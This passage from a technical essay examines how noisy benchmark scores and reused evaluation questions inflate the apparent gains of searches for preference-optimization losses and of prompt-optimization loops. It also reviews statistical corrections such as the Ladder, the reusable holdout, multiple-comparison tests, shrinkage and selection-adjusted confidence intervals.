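The 95% intervals extend about 1.5 to 2 points in each direction. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, a result that a random ranking would produce one time in 70. The intervals of the pairwise losses overlap. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%.

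Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every loss does about as well as DPO or worse, although their table shows SimPO and ORPO slightly ahead. The seven DiscoPOP losses all compare the two answers in a pair, so they belong to the family in which tuned losses barely differed. Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. Adjusting β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3, both more than LRML's lead over DPO.

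Each of these results is the best of at least 24 settings, so selection inflates it somewhat. Since every loss got the same number of attempts, the inflation should be roughly equal and mostly cancel out when the losses are compared. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each loss's three best settings on AlpacaEval, and the pairwise losses still scored higher for the 8-billion-parameter model.

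*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 training methods, including several that use reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 runs. Each method got the same computing budget, with three values for each of three settings. DPO and IPO were among the best. This is good evidence that DPO is a strong control, but the comparison can't resolve small differences, because the win rates came from 200 prompts and a judge that was right only about 70% of the time. With that judge, a model that truly gives the better answer 60% of the time would appear to win 54% of the time, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

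Li ran the closest experiment to a repeated loss search, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds for each. On GSM8K, none of the 19 was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. Li concludes that changing the loss is typically worth only about 1 point.

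That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, which would have been significant as a single planned comparison (p = 0.013) but not as one of 19. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a loss with scores as consistent as ORPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach significance. Li also used the same β and learning rate for every loss, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

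The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on the harder MATH benchmark. A small difference on one benchmark may therefore be real but not help a developer working with another model or task.

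Preference losses can differ much more when the training data are poor. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) compared losses on simulated robot control tasks, where the simulator measures a trained program's performance exactly. When they flipped some of the preference labels or mixed good and bad demonstrations, many existing losses failed in distinct ways, and a search found losses that did much better than all of them. They chose simulations partly because comparisons on language models are expensive and noisy.

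The DiscoPOP search used a dataset filtered for highly rated answers, which may have been poorly suited to revealing large differences between loss functions. LRML could have a bigger advantage on data with many wrong labels, particularly if Lu and colleagues are right about what its unusual region does. They did not test this directly.

Gorbatovski, Spangher and Li did not test any of the seven DiscoPOP losses, and nobody seems to have independently re-tested LRML. The evidence that LRML makes better chat assistants than DPO still comes from one model trained with LRML and two trained with DPO.

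## What happens when every round reuses the same questions

The formula for selection inflation assumes that a developer lists all the candidates before scoring them, then picks the best. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 received each loss's score before it proposed the next one, and every loss was scored on the same 80 MT-Bench questions. An error that recurs from round to round can therefore affect which losses GPT-4 proposes. Suppose an early loss happens to suit the ten roleplay questions. GPT-4 receives a high score and proposes variations, which suit the same questions. After several rounds, the search may have specialized in those questions.

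Seeing only an average score each round can be enough to overfit badly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions that exploits this. An entrant who knows none of the answers submits random answers to a yes-or-no test many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half right, and then submits their majority vote on each question. With 80 questions and 100 random submissions, the best random submission would get about 64% right and the majority vote about 73%. On new questions, both would get 50%. The extra nine points come from using the scores to choose which submissions to combine, which the formula leaves out.

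GPT-4 can't do anything this precise, because a loss function can't target the answer to a particular question. GPT-4 can only change the shape of one curve, which affects the model's answers to every question.

### How GPT-4 used the scores

In the log that Lu and colleagues published, GPT-4 misread its scores at least twice. The first mistake, described earlier, was to rank its margin loss above the hinge loss and IPO. Two proposals later, it added the logistic and hinge losses together. The combined loss scored 7.7375, and GPT-4 wrote that it slightly outperformed the baseline logistic loss (DPO), which had scored 7.8875.

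The second mistake may have affected the search. GPT-4 kept the combination but gave the logistic part more weight, which scored 7.856, then made the weights depend on ρ, which scored 7.669. If it had read the score correctly, it might have dropped the idea after the first attempt. A stronger model would probably not misread the numbers, but it would still have only one noisy score for each loss.

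The log shows no sign that the proposals improved with feedback. Excluding the failed loss with label smoothing, the first seven candidates average 7.70 and the last six average 7.69. Only one of the 14 scored higher than DPO. With so few scores, noise could easily hide a small improvement.

Feedback did help in a side experiment where GPT-4 proposed losses for image classification. When Lu and colleagues withheld the scores, GPT-4's proposals performed worse and it made fewer improvements between rounds. Classification accuracy is measured without a judge, so those scores probably varied less than the MT-Bench scores.

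### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The best evidence on reused questions comes from searches for prompts, which are much cheaper to repeat than searches for losses. Hu and Tang had language models, mostly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, improve their own instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and the school mathematics of GSM8K. Each run started from an instruction of one sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each round had three steps:

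1. The model sees its current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The model answers the items in the selection set with each version. The set has 16, 64 or 256 items and stays the same in every round.
3. If the best new version scores higher than the current one, it takes its place. This rule is called greedy acceptance.

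Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items to measure how good they really were. The first rewrite often helped, particularly on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

Hu and Tang also used the 600 items to check the inflation formula. They repeatedly split the items at random, picked each round's best rewrite on one part, and used the other part to measure what fraction of its advantage over the round's average was real, which is the ratio the formula predicts. Across nine settings and 8 to 256 items, the predictions were off by an average of 0.064 assuming bell curves and 0.034 using the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the measured advantage was real.

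This is good evidence for the formula, although the predictions used data from the same runs they were tested on. The check also leaves out any effect of reuse, because random splits simulate a single choice on fresh items.

To measure that effect, Hu and Tang ran a second study, with hypotheses that they had written down in advance and eight runs for each setting. After 20 rounds of greedy acceptance, the results were as follows, in percentage points:

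| Task and model | Final score too high by, with 16 items | With 64 | With 256 | Real gain with 16 items | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but not clearly on the other two tasks, where the loops produced little real improvement with any number of items.

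The error grew over the rounds. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was too high by 7.6 points on average in rounds 1 to 3, by 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and by 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, the error rose from zero to only 1.7 points. These figures are relative to the starting instruction, whose own score may be too high or too low on a small set.

A search that starts from DPO already has a strong control, so it may more closely resemble another of Hu and Tang's experiments, which used a newer model, Qwen 3.5 4B, and started from a competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the loop's reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

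### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang found the same problem in two widely known prompt optimizers. GEPA studies a program's failures, rewrites its instruction and keeps a pool of promising versions, all of which it scores on the same validation items. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them. Both return the version with the best validation score. The table gives the gain implied by that score and the real gain, averaged over five runs:

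| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These are the optimizers' internal scores. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so its published gains do not have this error.

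Comparing the two optimizers helps separate the effect of feedback from the ordinary winner's curse. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list, and with 16 items its gains were overstated by less than the formula predicts (5.5 points compared with 9.0 on TREC, and 6.6 compared with 7.7 on Banking77). GEPA builds new versions from those that scored well. Where its overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction after 1,000 evaluations and 1.5 to 1.9 times in longer runs with 16 items. This pattern fits the idea that reuse adds an error that grows with the length of the search, though other errors in the formula could contribute.

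GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256. Scoring a version on a smaller validation set takes less compute, so the optimizer can try more versions. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had 91 versions in its pool with 16 items and 9 with 256. A search with a badly inflated score can therefore still find a good instruction. MIPROv2 tried the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC its real gain was twice as large with 256 items.

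### Lock-in

The error in the self-rewriting loops grew more slowly in later rounds. One possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. A lucky score helps a candidate become the incumbent, the version that later candidates are compared against. Later candidates without the same luck then have to beat a score that is too high.

Lock-in blocks both good and bad candidates. Suppose the incumbent in a loss search has a score that is 0.2 points too high, and each new score has a standard error of 0.1. A candidate that is truly 0.1 points better than the incumbent will beat it only 16% of the time, compared with 84% if the incumbent's score were accurate. A candidate that is 0.1 points worse will win only 0.1% of the time, compared with 16%.

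The pattern of acceptances fits this explanation. With 16 items, the gains of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the formula for fresh items. It is less clear how many real improvements the loops missed. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of the late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error, so they may be noise. The share of rewrites that improved by at least 1.8 points on the held-out items fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as fast as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

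Drawing new selection items in every round would prevent lock-in but also remove the protection against bad candidates. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and three runs, the loops accepted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence that reuse is better, because the test was small and exploratory, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

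### Stricter acceptance rules

Greedy acceptance keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, however small the difference. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that this rule is the weak point of self-improving systems and proposes a stricter test, which works like a series of bets:

1. Compare the candidate with the incumbent on one question at a time. Skip the question if both are right or both are wrong.
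2. Start with a stake of 1 and bet half of the current stake on the candidate each time. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, reject it.

Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the average stake never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops.

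This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 worthless candidates could still accept five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also assumes nobody picked the candidate for its score on the same questions.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen 2.5 models that evolved their prompts with 40 reused questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them didn't improve results on 120 fresh questions. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. PACE made almost no changes.

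PACE had a much smaller effect on the quality of the final prompts. In the first experiment, both rules raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the results with greedy acceptance varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction less harmful, the gain was 18 points with greedy acceptance and only 14 with PACE. In the second experiment, greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't lower the largest model's.

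Hu and Tang compared final results over whole runs, and none of the stricter rules in their main study reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a rule that picks a candidate on half of the items and confirms it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. An ordinary significance test did much worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected early rewrites that would have helped.

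Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. PACE's rule raised it by 0.02 because it almost never accepted anything. This advantage may disappear over a whole run because lock-in already makes greedy acceptance stricter. Hu and Tang did not test PACE's exact rule over whole runs, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. A developer who wants to avoid pointless changes has a good reason to use PACE, but there is little evidence that it finds better candidates.

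PACE would also reject nearly every candidate in a search among similar losses. When a candidate wins less than about 63% of the questions that aren't ties, the stake tends to shrink, even if the candidate really is better. If a loss is 0.1 points better than DPO on MT-Bench, and the paired differences follow a bell curve with the earlier standard deviation of 1.2 points, it would win only about 53% of the questions. Even with the best bet size, the test would typically need about 1,400 questions to accept it.

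### From prompts to preference losses

Hu and Tang's results may not fully carry over to a loss search. Their tasks have answer keys and fixed scoring rules, and each instruction needs no training and gets only one set of answers. Most of the error in a score therefore comes from the choice of items, and a similar instruction in a later round will share part of that error.

In a loss search, each candidate's score also depends on luck in training, in the sampled answers and in the judge's verdicts, and a variation of a lucky loss doesn't inherit that luck. With the illustrative values from the variance formula, the interaction between candidate and question accounts for only 9% of the variance of a score from one training run and 80 questions. If those values are roughly right, errors should build up much less than they did with prompts.

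A judge's systematic errors can still build up. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, GPT-4 may move gradually towards losses that produce wordier models, and the scores will rise at each step, even on fresh questions.

Lock-in could be more serious than with prompts, because it depends on the incumbent's whole error, including luck in training. DPO's score of 7.888 was probably lucky. Suppose its true score is 7.80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.089, in line with the earlier estimates. A loss that is really 0.05 points better than DPO would then score below 7.888 about two times in three. GPT-4 could still build on such a loss, since the DiscoPOP search had no acceptance rule, but it would probably treat the score as a failure.

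### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Instead of changing which candidates a search accepts, an organizer can limit what the search learns from each score. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which entrants submit many solutions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It works as follows, if higher scores are better:

1. Store the best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, calculate its score but keep it secret.
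3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed margin, η (eta), round it to a multiple of η, store it and show it to the entrant.
4. Otherwise, show the entrant the old best score again.

An entrant who submits random answers now learns almost nothing, because nearly every submission gets the same reply. If scores run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.1, the displayed score can improve only about ten times. This limits how many different paths the search can take and therefore how closely it can adapt to the questions.

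Blum and Hardt prove that after t submissions on n questions, the chance that the displayed score differs from the best true score by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

For 100 submissions and 80 questions, the best choice of η is about 0.2, and ε has to be about 0.6 to reduce the chance of exceeding the error bound to 5%. The bound is their sum, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.2 points on MT-Bench's scale from 1 to 10, so the guarantee is useless with this few questions. The Ladder would need about 200,000 questions to guarantee an error of no more than half a point.

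This is partly because the proof covers the worst possible search and the noisiest possible scores. But even for a fixed list of 100 models with no feedback, the standard bound that Blum and Hardt quote allows an error of 2.0 points with 80 questions. They also show that no method's error can shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of questions. All these bounds treat each trained model as fixed, so they don't cover random variation between training runs.

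According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions the Ladder needs also grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant uses. Several loss searches that share results and use the same questions would have the same effect as several accounts.

The Ladder can still be useful as a rule of thumb. Blum and Hardt describe a version that sets the margin to one standard error of the paired difference, which would be 0.13 points on MT-Bench under the earlier assumptions. The highest score in the DiscoPOP search was only 0.09 points above DPO's. If the search had started from DPO's score, GPT-4 would have received 7.888 as the score for each of the roughly 100 losses. This would have kept it from reacting to small differences, but it would also have hidden useful information about large ones, such as the 6.425 scored by the loss with label smoothing.

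This version of the Ladder doesn't prevent the ordinary winner's curse either. With a margin of one standard error, a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent passes about 16% of the time, so with 100 equally good loss functions, some will almost certainly pass by luck.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in 2015, hides information in a different way. It uses a working set of questions, which researchers can use freely, and a holdout set, which they never see. For each candidate, a program compares the scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the working-set score, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The program also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that researchers can't work out the exact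 holdout score from its replies.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single question. On MT-Bench, one question can change the average by up to 9/80, or 0.11 points, more than the largest lead over DPO in the DiscoPOP search. Splitting the 80 questions into two sets of 40 would double the maximum change to 0.23 points.

The formal guarantees are no more useful here than the Ladder's. Blum and Hardt quote an error bound from a closely related paper by the same researchers. For k candidates and n questions, it is proportional to k^(1/5) (ln k)^(3/5) / n^(2/5). With 100 candidates and 80 questions, the bound is 1.09 times an unstated constant, while scores only run from 0 to 1.

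Both methods suit much larger test sets. Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition whose public leaderboard used 3,600 test samples. The ranking barely differed from that of the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting.

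## Confidence intervals for a loss chosen because it scored highest

The Ladder and the reusable holdout are used during a search. Once the search has finished, a developer can still correct the winner's score or its confidence interval. Different methods estimate how good the winner is, test whether any candidate beats DPO, or identify which candidates could be the best.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of a score. For a candidate that nobody picked for its score, the interval contains the true score 95% of the time. The winner's score is more likely to be too high, so its interval misses more often. Suppose K losses are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The winner's interval then contains the true score only if the largest of the K errors is between −1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. The probability of this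 is

0.975^K − 0.025^K.

For two candidates, it is still exactly 95%, although nearly all the misses are now overestimates. With more candidates, the coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true score) falls quickly:

| Candidates | Coverage if all are equally good | Coverage if true scores vary as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 86% |
| 100 | 8% | 60% |

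The best of 100 equally good losses scores 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so its true score usually lies below its entire 95% confidence interval.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found the same problem in simulations based on JOBSTART, a job-training program that researchers tested at 13 American sites in the 1980s. When no site had any real effect, the ordinary 95% interval for the best-looking site contained the true effect less than 75% of the time. The formula above gives 72% for 13 candidates, although it assumes equal standard errors and the sites' standard errors differed. With the differences in effect between sites that Andrews and colleagues considered most realistic, coverage was still below 82%.

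### What 80 questions allow

A 95% interval based on 80 questions can be slightly wrong even without selection. The normal interval uses 1.96 standard errors as if the standard error were known exactly, but developers estimate it from the same 80 questions. The t interval allows for this by using 1.99 standard errors. The bootstrap draws 80 questions at random from the 80, with replacement, and calculates their average score. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

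If the question scores follow a bell curve, the normal interval covers the true score 94.6% of the time, the t interval 95% and the bootstrap interval 94.5%. Their widths differ by about 2%, so the choice of interval matters far less than the effect of picking the loss because it scored highest.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, are unsafe on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their 20,000 simulated tests of 100 right-or-wrong questions each, 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also covered it less than 95% of the time. Both methods fail if a model gets every question right, because the interval then has zero width.

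The job-search company Indeed found better coverage in its simulation. With 100 inputs and a model that was right 70% of the time, bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time, and normal intervals did about as well as the bootstrap in Indeed's direct comparisons. The two findings are probably compatible, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so their simulation included models that get nearly everything right or wrong, for which these intervals are least reliable.

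MT-Bench grades are less extreme than right-or-wrong scores, and the differences in grade between two similar models should be fairly symmetric, so a normal or t interval is probably adequate for 80 paired differences. It would be less reliable if two models got identical grades on most questions and very different ones on a few. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, but their versions are for right-or-wrong answers and don't apply directly to a ten-point scale.

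A developer who uses the bootstrap on MT-Bench should keep both turns of a question together, along with any repeated answers to it. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs each, resampling whole inputs gave 95.2% coverage. Also resampling the runs within each input raised coverage to 98.9%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

### Many candidates against one control

To find out whether any candidate beats DPO, a developer can require a larger lead. If there is only one candidate and the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the candidate has to lead by 1.64 standard errors. But if 100 candidates are all exactly as good as DPO, at least one will lead by that much about 56% of the time.

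The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each is tested at 0.05%, which requires a lead of 3.29 standard errors. If the paired standard error is 0.13, as assumed earlier, that is a lead of 0.43 points on MT-Bench, or 0.44 with the t distribution.

The Bonferroni correction works whatever the correlations between the comparisons, but it is stricter than necessary here. All the comparisons share one DPO score, so false alarms tend to occur in the same searches, and fewer searches have any. Dunnett's test, a standard method since the 1950s for comparing many treatments with one control, accounts for this. If DPO's score is as noisy as each candidate's, the required lead for 100 candidates falls to 3.05 standard errors, or 0.40 points. DBAQL, the top scorer in the DiscoPOP search, led DPO by 0.09 points, which is less than this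 threshold.

White's Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000, finds the threshold by resampling instead of assuming a bell curve and a particular correlation. It requires every candidate's score on every question:

1. For each candidate, calculate the difference from DPO on each question.
2. Subtract the candidate's average difference from all of its differences, so that every candidate is exactly level with DPO.
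3. Draw 80 questions with replacement, using the same questions for all the candidates, and record the largest lead over DPO.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. If the real top lead is larger than 95% of the recorded ones, conclude that at least one candidate beats DPO.

If many candidates do well on the same questions, their leads rise and fall together in the draws, which automatically lowers the threshold. Poor candidates make real improvements harder to detect, because Step 2 raises even a clearly bad loss to DPO's level, so each one adds another chance of a large lead.

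All three methods miss many real improvements. Suppose the average candidate is as good as DPO, and both the errors and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then about half of the 100 candidates are better than DPO, but Dunnett's test would detect an improvement in only about one search in four. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that none of the losses is better.

A positive result doesn't make the winner's score accurate either, but subtracting the threshold from the winner's measured lead gives a cautious lower limit on its true lead. If the winner leads DPO by 0.50 points and the threshold is 0.40, the developer can be 95% confident that the winner's true lead is at least 0.10.

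If a developer uses the same threshold to keep every candidate within 0.40 points of the top score, the truly best loss will be among them at least 95% of the time. This rule would eliminate none of the losses in Lu and colleagues' table, because even the lowest scorer, KTO, was only 0.375 points below DBAQL.

### Shrinking the scores towards their average

Shrinkage estimates how good the winner is. It requires all the candidates' scores and the standard error of a single score. Suppose ten losses score 7.95, 7.88, 7.84, 7.80, 7.78, 7.74, 7.72, 7.68, 7.62 and 7.59, and repeated runs have shown that the standard error is 0.08. The calculation has four steps:

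1. The ten scores have a mean of 7.76 and a variance of 0.0129.
2. Noise accounts for 0.08², or 0.0064, of this variance. The remaining 0.0065 is the estimated variance of the true scores.
3. The reliability is 0.0065/0.0129, or 0.50.
4. The winner is 0.19 points above the mean. Half of this is about 0.10, so its corrected score is 7.86.

Shrinkage lowers the runner-up's score from 7.88 to 7.82 and halves its gap to the winner. The standard deviation of a true score after shrinkage is the standard error times the square root of the reliability, or 0.057. The winner's 95% interval is therefore 7.74 to 7.97, compared with 7.79 to 8.11 without shrinkage. The probability that the winner is better than the runner-up is only about 67%.

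If the assumptions are right, these figures need no further correction for selection, because the search picked the winner only by its measured score, which the calculation already uses.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally noisy. If some losses train less steadily than others, shrinkage moves their scores further towards the mean, so a loss with a slightly lower but steadier score may rank first. This partly offsets the advantage that unsteady losses have when the highest raw score is chosen.

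Shrinkage depends heavily on the estimated reliability. In the example, the winner's corrected score would be 7.90 if the standard error were 0.06 and 7.80 if it were 0.10. Even if the standard error is known exactly, ten scores are too few to estimate the variance of the true scores well, so the 95% range for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.85. With 100 candidates and the same spread, it would run from 0.35 to 0.63, so shrinkage is more dependable in large searches.

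The calculation also assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve. Bradley Efron's 2011 paper on selection bias uses a formula that doesn't need this assumption, known as Tweedie's formula:

corrected score = x + e² × (slope of log f at x).

Here x is the measured score, e is its standard error and f is the density of all the measured scores. Where high scores quickly become rarer, log f slopes steeply downwards and the correction is large. If f is a bell curve, the formula gives the same answer as the four steps above. Otherwise a developer has to estimate the slope from the data, which is hardest at the winner's score because there are few other scores near the top of the range.

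Andrews and colleagues tested bell-curve shrinkage on estimates of how much American neighborhoods improve children's later incomes. In simulations based on these data, the intervals for the selected neighborhoods had coverage ranging from 1% to just over 80%, depending on the region. Coverage tended to be lower where the bell curve fitted worse. A loss search may have a similar problem if a few candidates are very bad, or if many are nearly as good as DPO and almost none are better.

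### Intervals that account for the selection

Andrews and colleagues developed confidence intervals for the winner that don't assume anything about the distribution of true scores. Computing them requires the scores, their standard errors and any correlations between the scores. Like shrinkage, these intervals estimate how good the winner is.

The conditional interval accounts for the fact that a candidate wins only if it beats the runner-up. If the errors are independent, the winner's score follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. For each possible true score, the developer calculates the probability that a score drawn from this curve would be at least as high as the winner's. The 95% interval contains the true scores for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The corrected estimate is the true score for which the probability is 50%, and it is equally likely to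 be too high or too low.

The result depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up. With a winning score of 7.95 and a standard error of 0.08, as in the shrinkage example, the 95% intervals for ten candidates are as follows:

| Method | Runner-up at 7.88 | Runner-up at 7.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.79 to 8.11 | 7.79 to 8.11 |
| Projection | 7.73 to 8.17 | 7.73 to 8.17 |
| Conditional | 7.60 to 8.10 | 5.59 to 8.05 |
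| Hybrid | 7.68 to 8.11 | 7.67 to 8.05 |

The projection interval is the simplest correction. For ten candidates, it extends 2.80 standard errors on each side of the winner's observed score, no matter how far ahead the winner is. If every candidate gets an interval this wide, all ten intervals contain their true scores at once 95% of the time, so the winner's interval contains its true score at least that often.

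The conditional interval becomes very wide when the runner-up is close. A winning score just above the cutoff is consistent with a true score slightly below the cutoff or far below it, because a loss with a very low true score, when it wins at all, usually wins by a tiny margin. Such intervals can even be infinitely long (*Valuing Winners*, 2026).

 The conditional estimate also becomes implausible. With the runner-up at 7.94, it is 7.52, lower than any of the ten measured scores.

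*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple version of the rule for independent scores tested against a fixed target. The winner passes only if its p-value is smaller than the significance level times the next smallest p-value. At the 5% level, if the runner-up's p-value is 0.02, the winner's must be below 0.001. A search with many similar losses will rarely produce such a gap.

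The hybrid interval keeps the conditional interval from becoming extremely wide. The developer first calculates a very cautious projection interval, with 99.5% coverage, and then calculates the conditional interval using only the true scores inside it. A small adjustment to the second step keeps the overall coverage at 95% or more. In the neighborhood data, the average width was 1.1 percentile points for the ordinary intervals, 3.6 for the hybrid ones and 21.5 for the conditional ones.

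The hybrid interval gives a weaker guarantee in return. The conditional interval has 95% coverage for each possible winner separately, so it is still valid if a developer looks at the result only when a particular loss wins. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval has 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners. That is enough if the search reports its result no matter which loss wins, and Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default.

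When one candidate is far ahead, both intervals are almost the same as the ordinary one. In the real JOBSTART data, the San Jose site had an estimated effect of more than $6,500 per person over two years, so far ahead of the other sites that neither correction changed the estimate by more than $3. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes the hybrid method for never returning completely to the ordinary interval, because it always reserves part of its permitted error for the projection step. The paper proposes an alternative that concentrates on the candidates near the top.

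The same method can predict the result of a repeat study. When researchers tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 other sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. The prediction intervals, corrected for selection, contained only positive values, so the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure. If a winning loss does badly in a later test, a developer can use the same calculation to check whether something besides selection, such as a difference in the training setup, contributed to the result.

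### Resampling fewer questions

Xu and colleagues, whose correction for SWE-bench Verified came up earlier, estimate the inflation from the table of question scores. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, repeats the competition many times on random draws of m questions from the benchmark's N:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the m questions − its score on all N).

For a search on MT-Bench, the steps would be:

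1. Draw 51 of the 80 questions with replacement. The audit set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 51.
2. Find the candidate with the highest average on these 51 questions, and subtract its average on all 80.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by √(51/80), or 0.80, because scores on 51 questions are noisier than scores on 80. Subtract the result from the real winner's score.

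Drawing fewer than N questions in each bootstrap resample helps because the measured gaps between equally good candidates are noise. An ordinary bootstrap treats these gaps as real, so it understates how easily another candidate could have scored highest. Smaller draws add noise that partly hides the gaps.

The formula for selection inflation implies that, with only 80 questions, the correction would remove about 78% of the inflation for 100 equally good losses, compared with 71% for an ordinary bootstrap. If the true scores vary twice as much as the errors, it would remove about 9% too much. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method can leave some bias or overcorrect when real differences are about as large as the noise.

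They applied it to 14 benchmarks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven were larger than 1 point. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Corrected top score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 |
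| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 |
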